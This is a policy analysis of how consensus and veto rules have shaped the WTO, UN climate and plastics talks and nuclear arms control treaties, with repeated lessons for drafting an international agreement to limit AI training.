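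In 2020 the EU, China and other members set up an interim substitute for the Appellate Body, using a WTO rule that lets the parties to a dispute agree on arbitration. The arrangement needed no consensus because it binds only those who join. More than 50 members have joined, counting EU states separately. Its first award came in December 2022, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. Neither the United States nor India has joined, so either can still block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals.

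The Appellate Body's seats are still empty. In March 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) again called a fully functioning dispute system a priority. At Yaoundé, the draft plan for WTO reform left dispute settlement to separate consultations in Geneva, and members failed to adopt the plan.

### Agreements waiting outside the rulebook

The investment facilitation agreement that India blocked in 2024 shows that a plurilateral agreement can gain broad support without entering the rulebook. Members launched the talks in 2017, and the resulting agreement commits governments to publish their investment rules and simplify their permits. By the end of the Yaoundé conference, 129 members supported it, and about 60 delegations had spoken there in favour of adding it to the rulebook, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *MC14*. Turkey dropped its earlier opposition at the conference, but India was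 still the exception when the EU later told the General Council that virtually every member but one was in favour.

India argues that investment is outside the WTO's mandate, because members dropped it from their negotiations in 2004, and that a group cannot bring in a subject without everyone's agreement. It also fears that the organisation will fragment, with well-staffed delegations choosing the new subjects they like while older promises on agriculture go unmet. The EU replies that countries that stay out of the investment agreement would lose nothing and would even share the benefits. That reply addresses objections to this agreement more than India's worry about future ones. If groups can add agreements freely, India can no longer offer its consent, one of its few bargaining chips, in return for progress on food and farming.

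Other developing countries are ambivalent about plurilateral agreements. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group has "nothing positive to say" about them, although two thirds of its members are in the investment agreement. India circulated a paper on safeguards for such agreements in September 2026, so it may be willing to discuss terms.

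The e-commerce agreement is separate from the moratorium. It sets rules on electronic contracts, invoices and customs paperwork, and permanently bans duties among its parties. Members finished negotiating it in 2024 and, by Hogan Lovells' count, failed six times to bring it into the WTO framework. At Yaoundé, a coalition that now has 67 members declared that they would apply it among themselves in the meantime. They account for roughly 70% of world trade, according to Borlini (2026), in *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*, and they hope to bring the agreement into force by mid-2027.

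Their plan gives the WTO's director-general and staff a role in running the agreement. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes the long argument this caused in July. Pakistan objected to a group using the WTO's institutions without consensus, but not to the agreement's content. India feared it would set a precedent. The United States, which has pressed harder than anyone for a ban on digital duties, is not a party and insisted that this was not a WTO agreement. Singapore had argued in May that an agreement negotiated at the WTO obviously belongs there.

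The objectors can keep the e-commerce agreement out of WTO law, but they cannot stop 67 governments from applying it among themselves. Borlini sees this as both a relief and a risk, because the WTO's shared core may weaken if coalitions make all the new rules.

Consensus does not explain all of the WTO's troubles. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) reviewed a busy three weeks of meetings that autumn, found no substantive progress in any of them, and attributed this to governments being preoccupied with wars, energy prices and constantly changing tariffs. A majority vote would not make those governments care about fisheries subsidies, though it might have saved the moratorium, which few members still openly opposed by May.

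### What carries over to AI

A limit on AI training that needed regular renewal by consensus would have the same weakness as the moratorium, and probably a worse case of it. Governments might give up little by agreeing to the limit at first, but much more by renewing it after developers became able to build more powerful models.

Even if drafters apply reverse consensus to inspectors' findings, a single state could still disable the inspectorate if it can block the appointment of inspectors, as happened with the Appellate Body. The protection has to cover appointments and budgets too, for instance by letting inspectors stay on until their successors arrive.

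The workarounds are much harder to copy in an AI agreement. Trade concessions are divisible, so if 67 members drop duties among themselves, they get most of the benefit of a wider deal and lose only the trade they would have done with those outside it. A limit on AI training that left out the United States or China would leave much of the danger in place, because either is probably an indispensable state.

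Trade concessions are also reciprocal, and the WTO relies on this to enforce its rulings. If a member keeps an illegal tariff, the injured member can impose matching duties. Governments could not sensibly answer a forbidden AI training run with another one, since that would add to the risk they had agreed to reduce. They would need a different kind of penalty, such as cutting off chip supplies or raising tariffs.

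A lapse would also matter more for an AI limit than it did for the digital moratorium. When members revived the moratorium in 2001, they backdated it to cover the gap, and little had happened during that time. A developer that already had enough chips could begin a large training run the day after an AI limit expired, and the finished model would still exist after the limit was renewed.

Rockwell's remark about the United States may be the most useful one for AI negotiators. The US government let the moratorium lapse because it thought it could do nearly as well without it. A government that believes it is winning the race to build advanced AI could see an expiring limit the same way, and no voting rule would make it want to renew that limit.

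## How have climate talks coped without a voting rule?

WTO members can vote when consensus fails, though they almost never do. Members of the UN climate convention mostly can't, because in more than thirty years they have never agreed on a general voting rule. To reach decisions anyway, chairs have sometimes declared a consensus while a delegation was objecting, and negotiators have asked less of each state.

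### Why there is no voting rule

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, signed in 1992, required its members to adopt rules of procedure at their first annual conference, or COP, held in Berlin in 1995. The secretariat drafted a standard set. Draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds majority to decide only if efforts to reach consensus had failed.

Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, describes how Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters fought this rule on the advice of US lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests. They wanted all substantive decisions to require consensus so that they could stop a stronger treaty. The convention requires members to adopt their rules by consensus, so these states could block the rule and keep their veto.

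Like the oil exporters, donor countries wanted a veto, especially the United States and France. They insisted on consensus for decisions about money because recipients would always outnumber them. Negotiators proposed a compromise that required separate majorities of donors and recipients, but the United States and some EU countries refused it. The oil exporters then offered to decide everything, including finance, by a three-quarters vote, knowing that the donors would refuse.

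Members apply all the draft rules except rule 42, the voting rule, according to a note by the convention's secretariat (UNFCCC, 1997). In 1995, governments chose Bonn as the secretariat's home through three rounds of secret ballots, but they were already so wary of voting that they called the process an "informal confidential survey".

Members can, however, vote to amend the convention by a three-quarters majority, and the same rule applies to the two treaties built on it, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using this power to write a voting rule into the convention itself, which would have avoided the need for consensus on the rules of procedure. But each government would have had to ratify the amendment, so the voting rule might have applied to only some members. The proposal never gained enough support. Goodfellow (2026) reported in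 *The COP we need*, a blog that campaigns for voting, that members put it on hold again on the opening day of COP31 in November 2026.

### What chairs have counted as consensus

The climate talks have no agreed definition of consensus. By UN custom, the chair announces that there are no objections and bangs a gavel, so in practice the chair has some freedom to decide what counts as an objection.

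| Conference | Who objected | What the chair did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries | Accepted that there was no consensus | The conference "took note" of the accord without adopting it |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | Overruled the objection | Agreements adopted |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, backed by Belarus and Ukraine | Ignored Russia's request to speak | Amendment adopted |
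| Antalya, 2026 | The EU, the UK, Norway, Panama and several small vulnerable states | Conceded that there was no agreement | Pact not adopted |

A group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, settled the Copenhagen Accord in private, and six countries objected to both the process and the content. A year later, the Cancún conference adopted much of the same content. Only Bolivia objected, and the chair, Patricia Espinosa, told delegates that "one delegation does not have the right to veto".

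The chair in Doha gavelled the deal through while Russia was plainly asking to speak. Russia objected to new limits on the surplus emission allowances that it and its neighbours held. The following June, it retaliated by demanding a debate on how the convention takes decisions, and the resulting fight over the agenda stopped one of the convention's two permanent negotiating bodies from working for a whole session.

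Chairs have been less bold on other occasions. In 2018 the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia blocked text that would have "welcomed" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. In 2021 negotiators changed a call to "phase out" coal to "phase down" after objections led by China, India and South Africa.

These cases are few, and some chairs were more skilful than others, but what the objectors could withhold seems to have mattered as much as their number. The Cancún Agreements could work without Bolivia, and the Doha amendment could work without Russia, which had already refused to take on a new target. A statement on coal that China and India rejected would have achieved much less. If an AI agreement relied on similar flexibility, a chair might gavel through a limit over a small state's objection, but would gain nothing by overruling the United States or China.

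### Kyoto's targets ran out

The Doha amendment was meant to save the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that gave industrialised countries binding emission targets. The targets averaged about 5% below 1990 levels and covered only 2008 to 2012. The protocol would continue after that, but without emission limits unless its parties agreed on new ones. A country could receive a new target only with its written consent.

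The parties to the Kyoto Protocol began negotiating a second commitment period in 2005 and adopted the amendment creating it on 8 December 2012, 23 days before the first period ended. The amendment then needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, or 144 of 192. Most parties were developing countries that had no targets and so had little reason to hurry. The 144th acceptance came in October 2020, and the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the eight-year period it was supposed to govern.

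By then the protocol covered much less. The United States had never ratified it. Canada, which was far from meeting its first target, withdrew. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but took no target for the second period, and the countries that did take one produced only about 15% of global emissions. Their targets were also modest. The EU promised a 20% cut by 2020, which it had already written into its own law in 2009.

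Canada, Japan and Russia had announced their decisions before the Doha conference, so the expiry date and the slow ratification do not fully explain the outcome. The three countries complained that the protocol put no limits on the United States or China, the two largest emitters. The expiry date made it easier for Japan and Russia to act on that complaint, because they could drop their limits without withdrawing from the protocol.

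The eight-year wait did less harm than it might have because the EU and others carried out their targets under domestic law. Governments that lacked such laws, or wanted proof that others were bound before acting themselves, would have had good reason to wait. An AI compute threshold revised by the same procedure would be far out of date by the time it bound anyone.

### Paris let each state write its own pledge

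The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each government decide what to pledge, which removed the hardest question from the negotiation. Members must submit a new pledge every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last, but a government that misses its target breaks no treaty obligation. Negotiators therefore needed consensus only on the framework, and no state could veto another's pledge.

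They also tailored the text to the states they most needed. On the last day, US officials noticed that one clause said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, a wording that might have required approval by a hostile Senate. The secretariat read out a change to "should" in a list of technical corrections. The chair then declared the agreement adopted without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak.

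Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, which had 195 parties at its peak, including the EU. It also avoided Kyoto's problem with expiry, since a pledge can run out while the agreement continues. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including this one, sets conditions under which the whole treaty would end.

This approach has produced pledges too weak to meet the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments carried out their pledges in full, and by 2.8°C under their current policies. By the end of September 2025, more than seven months after the original deadline, only 60 parties had set new targets for 2035, although others followed later that year. In its 2026 reports, the agency judged that the world could no longer avoid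 exceeding 1.5°C, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

These figures don't show that a stricter treaty would have done better. Projected warming was 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement and has since fallen by roughly a degree, partly because solar panels and batteries became cheap. A treaty with binding targets might have left most of the world's emissions uncovered, as Kyoto did.

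The Paris Agreement was also fairly easy to leave. The United States first left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. President Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. That month Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the underlying convention. The UN Environment Programme estimated that the exit from Paris would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. No other government had followed by the time the Paris withdrawal took effect. The others had not made their pledges conditional on American ones, so the agreement survived the loss of the world's second-largest emitter.

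The best thing about self-set pledges is that each tonne of carbon dioxide a country avoids does a little good whatever the others do. That advantage depends on the problem, though. If the danger comes from a single AI training run that goes too far, restraint by 190 governments may achieve very little when one more sets itself a generous limit.

### Belém and Antalya

With the Paris Agreement and its detailed rulebook finished, the annual conferences have less to legislate. Depledge thinks their main role is increasingly to send political signals to governments and investors. The most important signal came from COP28 in Dubai in 2023, which called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels". Countries then fought over whether to build on that phrase.

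Consensus shaped COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, from the start. The hosts left several contentious topics off the formal agenda and handled them in separate consultations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025). More than 80 countries pressed unsuccessfully for a roadmap away from fossil fuels, and the final text contained no firm commitment, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 in Türkiye seen as opportunity to revive climate action* (2026). Brazil launched its own roadmap as a voluntary initiative.

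A year later in Antalya, the same disagreement blocked the main political text. Turkey and Australia, which jointly led COP31, proposed an "Antalya Pact" that left out the words "fossil fuels" and gave a prominent role to carbon capture. According to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026), Chris Bowen, the Australian minister in charge of the negotiations, said afterwards that the EU and others had insisted on keeping the phrase, while Saudi Arabia insisted that "these words must be out". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours. The conference ended on 22 November, nearly 50 hours late, and was the first since Copenhagen to finish without an overall political agreement.

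Here the more ambitious states refused the text, while the reluctant ones could accept it. This reverses the usual complaint about consensus, that a reluctant state forces everyone else to accept a weak text. The Paris Agreement and the Dubai decision both stayed in place without a pact, so the EU and its allies lost little by refusing a text that they thought would weaken both. The OPEC secretary general replied that the pact had recalled the Dubai decision in full, and that oil producers had been willing to accept the pact.

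Press reports gave very different figures for the opposition. European Parliament Research says that more than 130 parties refused the text, while Winters and Bittle (2026), in *How COP31 became climate diplomacy’s ‘darkest moment’*, put the figure at more than 90. Jen Iris Allan, a scholar who watched the closing session, writes in The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) that far fewer objected in the hall. Allan thinks the larger figure came from a letter in which around 130 countries asked for the outcome to reflect the Dubai commitment, and that journalists counted the signatories as objectors. Allan's account is probably the best of the three because it relies on who spoke, but it may miss some opponents who had no need to speak once the EU had objected.

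Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the pact's collapse. Writing for Third World Network and citing unnamed participants, they say that more than 100 developing countries did not support putting the fossil fuel roadmap in the text. Many of these countries had other objections to the pact, chiefly that rich countries had promised too little money, but were still willing to adopt it. The African Group had wanted at least $120 billion a year for adapting to climate change, which an earlier draft had included.

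Despite the collapse, members adopted decisions on adaptation, finance and support for workers in declining industries, though most were modest. Under draft rule 16, unfinished items go automatically onto the next conference's agenda. An item postponed this way can still be settled. Negotiators had earlier used the rule to send the global goal on adaptation to Antalya, according to Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?*, and the conference there reached a decision on it. But the rule can also postpone a question indefinitely, and the items members rolled over this time included how the convention takes decisions.

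### The plastics talks left the same rule open

Governments negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution, which they began in 2022 and meant to finish in two years, have had a similar argument. Their draft rule 38.1 allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort (Down To Earth, *INC-2 decides Open-Ended Working Group; may delay negotiations*). Saudi Arabia challenged the rule in Paris in 2023, with the support of Iran, India, Brazil and China (Dawn, *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*).

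The argument took up much of the session and ended with a statement that members held "different views" on the rule, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 31 May 2023* (2023). The draft rules still apply provisionally, so supporters can argue that they are entitled to a vote and opponents that they never agreed to one. Delegates at the same meeting were willing to elect officials by vote.

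The plastics treaty talks collapsed again in August 2025 and will resume in Nairobi in March 2027. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on it, according to the Associated Press report *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, published by KSL. The chair's new guide for negotiators includes optional wording that would leave production out of the treaty. Environmental groups were furious, but the chair has an obvious reason to offer this option, since the treaty needs everyone's agreement.

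IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, says that over 100 countries are ready to vote. That may not be enough, because a two-thirds majority would require 120 votes if 180 countries took part. Even if the vote succeeded, the United States and Saudi Arabia could decline to join the treaty and keep producing plastic.

### Would a vote have changed the results?

Depledge accepts that governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement without a voting rule. The plastics talks are also stuck, even though they have a voting rule, at least provisionally. Votes can also delay action. In 2025, members of the UN shipping agency voted to postpone a decision on pricing emissions. Grist doubts that voting would do much to solve the climate convention's problems.

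This suggests that the main obstacle is political. A majority vote in Antalya could not have made Saudi Arabia pump less oil. Governments can amend the climate treaties by a three-quarters vote, but this power has not produced deep emissions cuts because an amendment binds only the governments that accept it.

But oil exporters would hardly have spent decades defending the consensus rule if it made no difference. Depledge finds that small groups of objectors have weakened, delayed or killed many decisions. The damage is probably greatest where a majority could act without the objectors' help, for instance in running a work programme or telling governments what information to put in their pledges. Members failed to agree on either in Antalya.

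Political signals are a harder case. A majority could have adopted a call to move away from fossil fuels without the support of any oil exporter, but the call would have meant less. The Dubai decision impressed people because the oil exporters had accepted it.

The ambitious states might also well have lost if there had been a vote. The convention has 198 parties, so a two-thirds majority would take 132 votes if they all took part. The 130 countries that signed the letter would have fallen two votes short, even if none had changed sides. The pact that the EU rejected might have done better. Fewer than 50 countries spoke against it, even counting the EU's 27 members separately, and it would have passed easily if only those had voted no. But it would have failed if Winters and Bittle are right that more than 90 opposed it.

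Panama had warned before the final session that it would object to any decision that didn't allow a simple majority to decide when consensus failed (Goodfellow, *The COP We Need #6*, 2026). On 3 December Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, announced reforms that kept consensus. The secretariat will advise host governments more closely and do more diplomacy between conferences (Reuters, *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks*, The Straits Times, 2026). Stiell added that the UN would support members if they asked for further changes.

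States may find it hard to agree on which decisions should be subject to a veto. Donors have long wanted a veto over money, and oil exporters have wanted one over fossil fuels. In Antalya, the EU and a few small vulnerable states, some of which want majority voting, found that they needed a veto too.

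## What have vetoes done to arms control?

Governments are even less willing to let others vote on their weapons than on their emissions, so most arms control bodies work by consensus. Single states have prevented talks from starting, blocked a finished treaty, kept it from entering into force and stopped members of a working treaty from agreeing on a review. Some of these vetoes did far more damage than others.

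### The forum that cannot start

The Conference on Disarmament has 65 members, including every country with nuclear weapons. The conference and its predecessors negotiated the bans on biological and chemical weapons, but it has not completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban talks of 1996. In 2022 its members formally recognised this "longstanding impasse" in a decision reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026).

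For most of that time the leading candidate has been a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. Members agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995, and in 2009 they adopted a programme of work that included the talks. Pakistan joined that consensus but then objected to the practical arrangements, and the programme lapsed at the end of the year. Each programme covers only one annual session, so supporters must get every member to agree again each January.

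Pakistan objects that the treaty would stop new production of fissile material for weapons but leave existing stocks alone. It says this would upset the strategic balance in South Asia, according to Pacific Forum, a research institute. Explaining a vote at the UN in 2025, Pakistan called such a treaty a "non-starter" and said its main advocates were the few states for whom it would be "cost-free". That is a fair point, since the United States, Russia, the UK and France had all stopped producing the material long before.

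Pakistan also denies that it is the only obstacle. One of its ambassadors told the UN, Dawn reported, that members had no consensus on negotiating nuclear disarmament either. India had made a similar complaint in 1996, when one or two countries stopped the conference from setting up a committee on disarmament that most members wanted. Some of the governments that criticize Pakistan's veto have therefore benefited from the same rule.

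Pakistan held the rotating presidency of the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026. Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) reports that its ambassador said that when passengers on a bus cannot agree on a destination, the bus is not at fault. Members also cannot agree on which non-members may take part. In 2025 the conference received 32 requests from non-members and invited only 16 states, according to its annual report (Conference on Disarmament, 2025). Members did agree to set up five groups for informal discussion.

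Supporters could negotiate a fissile material treaty elsewhere, but without Pakistan it would mostly bind states that have already stopped production or never started.

### India and the test ban

Talks on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began at the conference in January 1994. India had been the first country to propose a halt to testing, forty years earlier, but by 1996 it opposed the draft. The treaty would ban nuclear explosions but allow computer simulations and laboratory experiments, which the established nuclear powers could use to keep improving their weapons. India wanted those powers to commit to eliminating their nuclear weapons within a fixed period, as its ambassador explained in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996).

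*Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that many delegates doubted India's sincerity. That May, an Indian government that lasted only twelve days had reportedly authorised nuclear tests. India carried out tests two years later.

In August 1996 India blocked the treaty. With Iran's support, it then blocked even a report on the talks that left out the treaty text. Supporters wanted to take the treaty to the UN General Assembly but had no official version of it. Moments before the meeting closed on 22 August, Belgium's ambassador interrupted a speech of thanks to ask the conference to issue the text as one of its documents. The president recorded the decision before anyone could object.

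A few hours later Australia asked the General Assembly to take up the treaty. Australia found 127 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's members, which ended any chance of amending the text. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against.

India complained that using a vote to get around the consensus rule set a bad precedent, and some states that voted for the treaty agreed. The Indian ambassador pointed out that supporters of nuclear disarmament also had a majority in Geneva but had never used it to bypass the rule. The vote got the treaty past India's veto in Geneva, but the text gave India a second veto by requiring its ratification before the treaty could enter into force.

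### Forty-four vetoes

The nuclear test ban treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it. According to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Graham, 2009), by a former US arms control official, China, Russia and the UK wanted to be sure of binding India, Pakistan and Israel. China in particular would not make a legal commitment to stop testing unless India did. To avoid singling out those three, the chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, listed the states that took part in the conference and had nuclear reactors.

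The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. This clause was meant to guarantee that the states that mattered would take part, but because negotiators couldn't force anyone to ratify, it gave each of the 44 a veto. India got one even though it had already announced that it would not sign. India's ambassador to the UN called this "an unwanted veto", and its ambassador in Geneva promised the General Assembly that the treaty would never enter into force with that clause in it.

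An earlier draft of the treaty had also backfired. It listed the 37 states due to host certain monitoring stations, on the theory that hosting a station implied commitment to it. India responded by withdrawing its stations.

The negotiators had considered several less risky formulas:

| Proposal | How the treaty would have entered into force |
|---|---|
| Australia, Japan and others | After a simple number of ratifications, such as 30 or 60 |
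| United States | If the treaty was not in force after two years, states that had ratified could waive the remaining conditions, provided all five recognised nuclear powers were among them |
| Ramaker, June 1996 | After about five and a half years, automatically, if 75 states had ratified and none of them asked for a conference |
| India, August 1996 | After any 65 ratifications |

Ramaker's proposal changed the default. If a ratifying state did ask for a conference, the states attending could bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds vote, and any that disagreed could postpone their own membership. India, the United States, Israel and Japan expressed interest, but China, Russia, Pakistan and the UK rejected it outright. UNIDIR's history calls the formula ingenious but says it came too late and was too complicated.

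A looser threshold for entry into force can push reluctant states to ratify. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, so it could start without the United States. As the start date approached in 1997, the Clinton administration warned the Senate that the United States would lose influence and important posts if it had not joined by then. The Senate approved the convention just in time. It faced no such deadline when it rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999, because that treaty could not start without the United States.

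The treaty now has 187 signatories and at least 178 ratifications, including 35 of the 44. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the nine missing states as the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and North Korea. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

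UNIDIR's history casts doubt on whether a looser clause would have lost the treaty China's signature, because China's ambassador called other issues make-or-break but never this one. Russia also reportedly suggested that the five recognised nuclear powers conclude a treaty among themselves and open it to others later. If both governments were bluffing, the other negotiators gave up a working treaty for very little, though they couldn't have known that in June 1996, with a deadline days away.

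### A test ban that is not in force

Even so, states have mostly behaved as if the ban were in force. China carried out its last announced test in July 1996. Since then, only India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the treaty, are known to have tested, and the most recent test was North Korea's in 2017. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, because the United States, Russia and the UK had stopped testing before anyone signed it, and computer simulations have since made tests less necessary.

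The signatories also built the monitoring system without waiting for the missing ratifications. The planned network includes 170 seismic stations, 60 stations that detect low-frequency sound in the air and 11 that detect sound underwater, along with sensors for radioactive particles. A data centre in Vienna analyses the results. The signatories of an AI agreement could likewise start counting chips before the agreement became binding.

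Signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot order inspections. Under the treaty, 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve one, and the council won't exist until the treaty is in force. The United States accuses China of having carried out a secret nuclear test in 2020. China denies it, and inspectors cannot visit the site to settle the question.

The norm against nuclear testing is also under strain. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. Inspections are also under financial pressure, according to *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

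### Three failed reviews of a working treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons, on condition that they pursue disarmament, and forbids all other parties from acquiring them. Every five years or so, the parties meet to review progress and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They last agreed on one in 2010.

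In 2015 the United States blocked the final document of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the next review conference's final document over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

At the 2026 NPT review conference, held in New York in April and May, the United States wanted the document to say that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned earlier US and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international safeguards, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

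The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight, removing paragraphs on North Korea, the safety of the Zaporizhzhia plant and the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries. The sentence on Iran stayed in brackets, meaning that delegates had not agreed on it. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no agreement and that he would not put the document forward.

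By not putting a draft to the conference, Viet spared the objectors from having to identify themselves. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the final day, explains that a president can do so to force opponents to object in public. Iran would have had to block a draft with the disputed sentence, and the United States a draft without it. Viet told reporters that no one "blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus", and that he had wanted to stay neutral.

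The US delegate blamed Iran anyway, saying that it had held the other members "hostage" and that the United States had been ready to accept the final draft. He then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving future reviews as a separate decision. These would have committed the nuclear powers to discussing their progress reports with other members. Japan supported the proposal, but Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

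The draft had lost most of its substance before the last day, so Iran was not the only problem. The five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm and even a call for urgent talks. India complained in 1996 that these states would restrict other countries' weapons and keep their own, and these deletions make that complaint look fairly strong. However, the US delegation failed to delete support for the test ban because most of the other parties insisted on keeping it.

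Blocking the review conference's final document did not change the obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members without nuclear weapons are still bound not to acquire them, the five members recognized as nuclear-weapon states are still bound to pursue disarmament, and international inspectors have the same legal powers as before. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, so it does not need a decision at these conferences to continue.

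Elbahtimy considers this argument too comforting, because a treaty also depends on governments believing in it and putting effort into it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, made a similar point when she urged the parties to take three failures in a row "very seriously". *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that the same divisions remained six months later.

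So far, few if any governments seem to have changed their nuclear policy because a review conference produced no document. In the early 1960s, US officials feared that 15 to 20 states would have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. Nine have them today, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The attacks on Iran, the missing information about its uranium and the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, seem much more dangerous than the lack of a conference document.

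International tension does not always prevent agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union helped the 1985 conference reach consensus when their arsenals were close to their Cold War peak. Both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they kept their own disputes out of the negotiations.

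### The biological weapons protocol

A veto left the Biological Weapons Convention in force but without any means of checking compliance. The 1972 treaty banned the weapons but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol that would require them to declare certain laboratories and open them to visits.

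By 2001 the chair had a draft of about 210 pages. That July the United States rejected it and said no amendment could fix it. US officials argued that inspectors would miss a determined cheat, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and that inspections would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiating group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members had to suspend their review conference for a year.

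The other members could have completed the protocol among themselves, as supporters of the test ban had done five years earlier. They never seriously tried, and the convention still has no inspectors. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, so a protocol without it would have exempted many of the most important laboratories while burdening American companies' competitors. Some other governments also had doubts about the draft and may have been relieved that Washington took the blame.

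### Leaving the consensus forum

Some states have left consensus forums to negotiate weapons bans elsewhere. In 1996 a consensus conference in Geneva restricted antipersonnel landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited any willing state to negotiate a full ban, and the participating states adopted one in Oslo in 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States took part in Oslo but withdrew when the others refused its requests, which included an exception for mines in Korea. After the Geneva forum failed in 2006 to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, Norway organised a similar process for those weapons.

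The United States had made consensus a condition of taking part in the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations, so the treaty's supporters went to the General Assembly only after three states had blocked the text in 2013. By then the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, had already shaped the text, and it voted in favour. Russia, China and India abstained.

The states behind the 2017 nuclear ban treaty started in the General Assembly. They had given up on persuading the nuclear powers and hoped to stigmatise the weapons instead.

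| Treaty | Major powers outside | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | United States, Russia, China, India | Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and legal trade has almost stopped |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | United States, Russia, China, India | Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared |
| Arms trade, 2013 | United States (signed but never ratified), Russia, India | Members must assess the risk of war crimes before approving exports; China joined in 2020 |
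| Nuclear ban, 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states | More than 70 states have joined, but no nuclear-armed state has disarmed |

The landmine ban had the most influence on states that did not join. The United States, for example, kept its policy close to the treaty's rules for years. That influence weakened when governments felt threatened. Russia has used both mines and cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, the United States has supplied Ukraine with both, and several European countries have left the landmine treaty.

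The nuclear ban has had less effect. It has attracted members more slowly than the other main treaties on weapons of mass destruction, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). Nuclear-armed states ignore it. Its supporters reply that norms take decades to work, which may be true but is hard to test.

Landmines suited a treaty without the major powers because most victims lived in countries that were willing to join, and each of those countries could make its own land safer whatever the United States or Russia did. Nuclear weapons are different because nine governments hold all of them. Limits on AI training would probably also depend on a few states joining.

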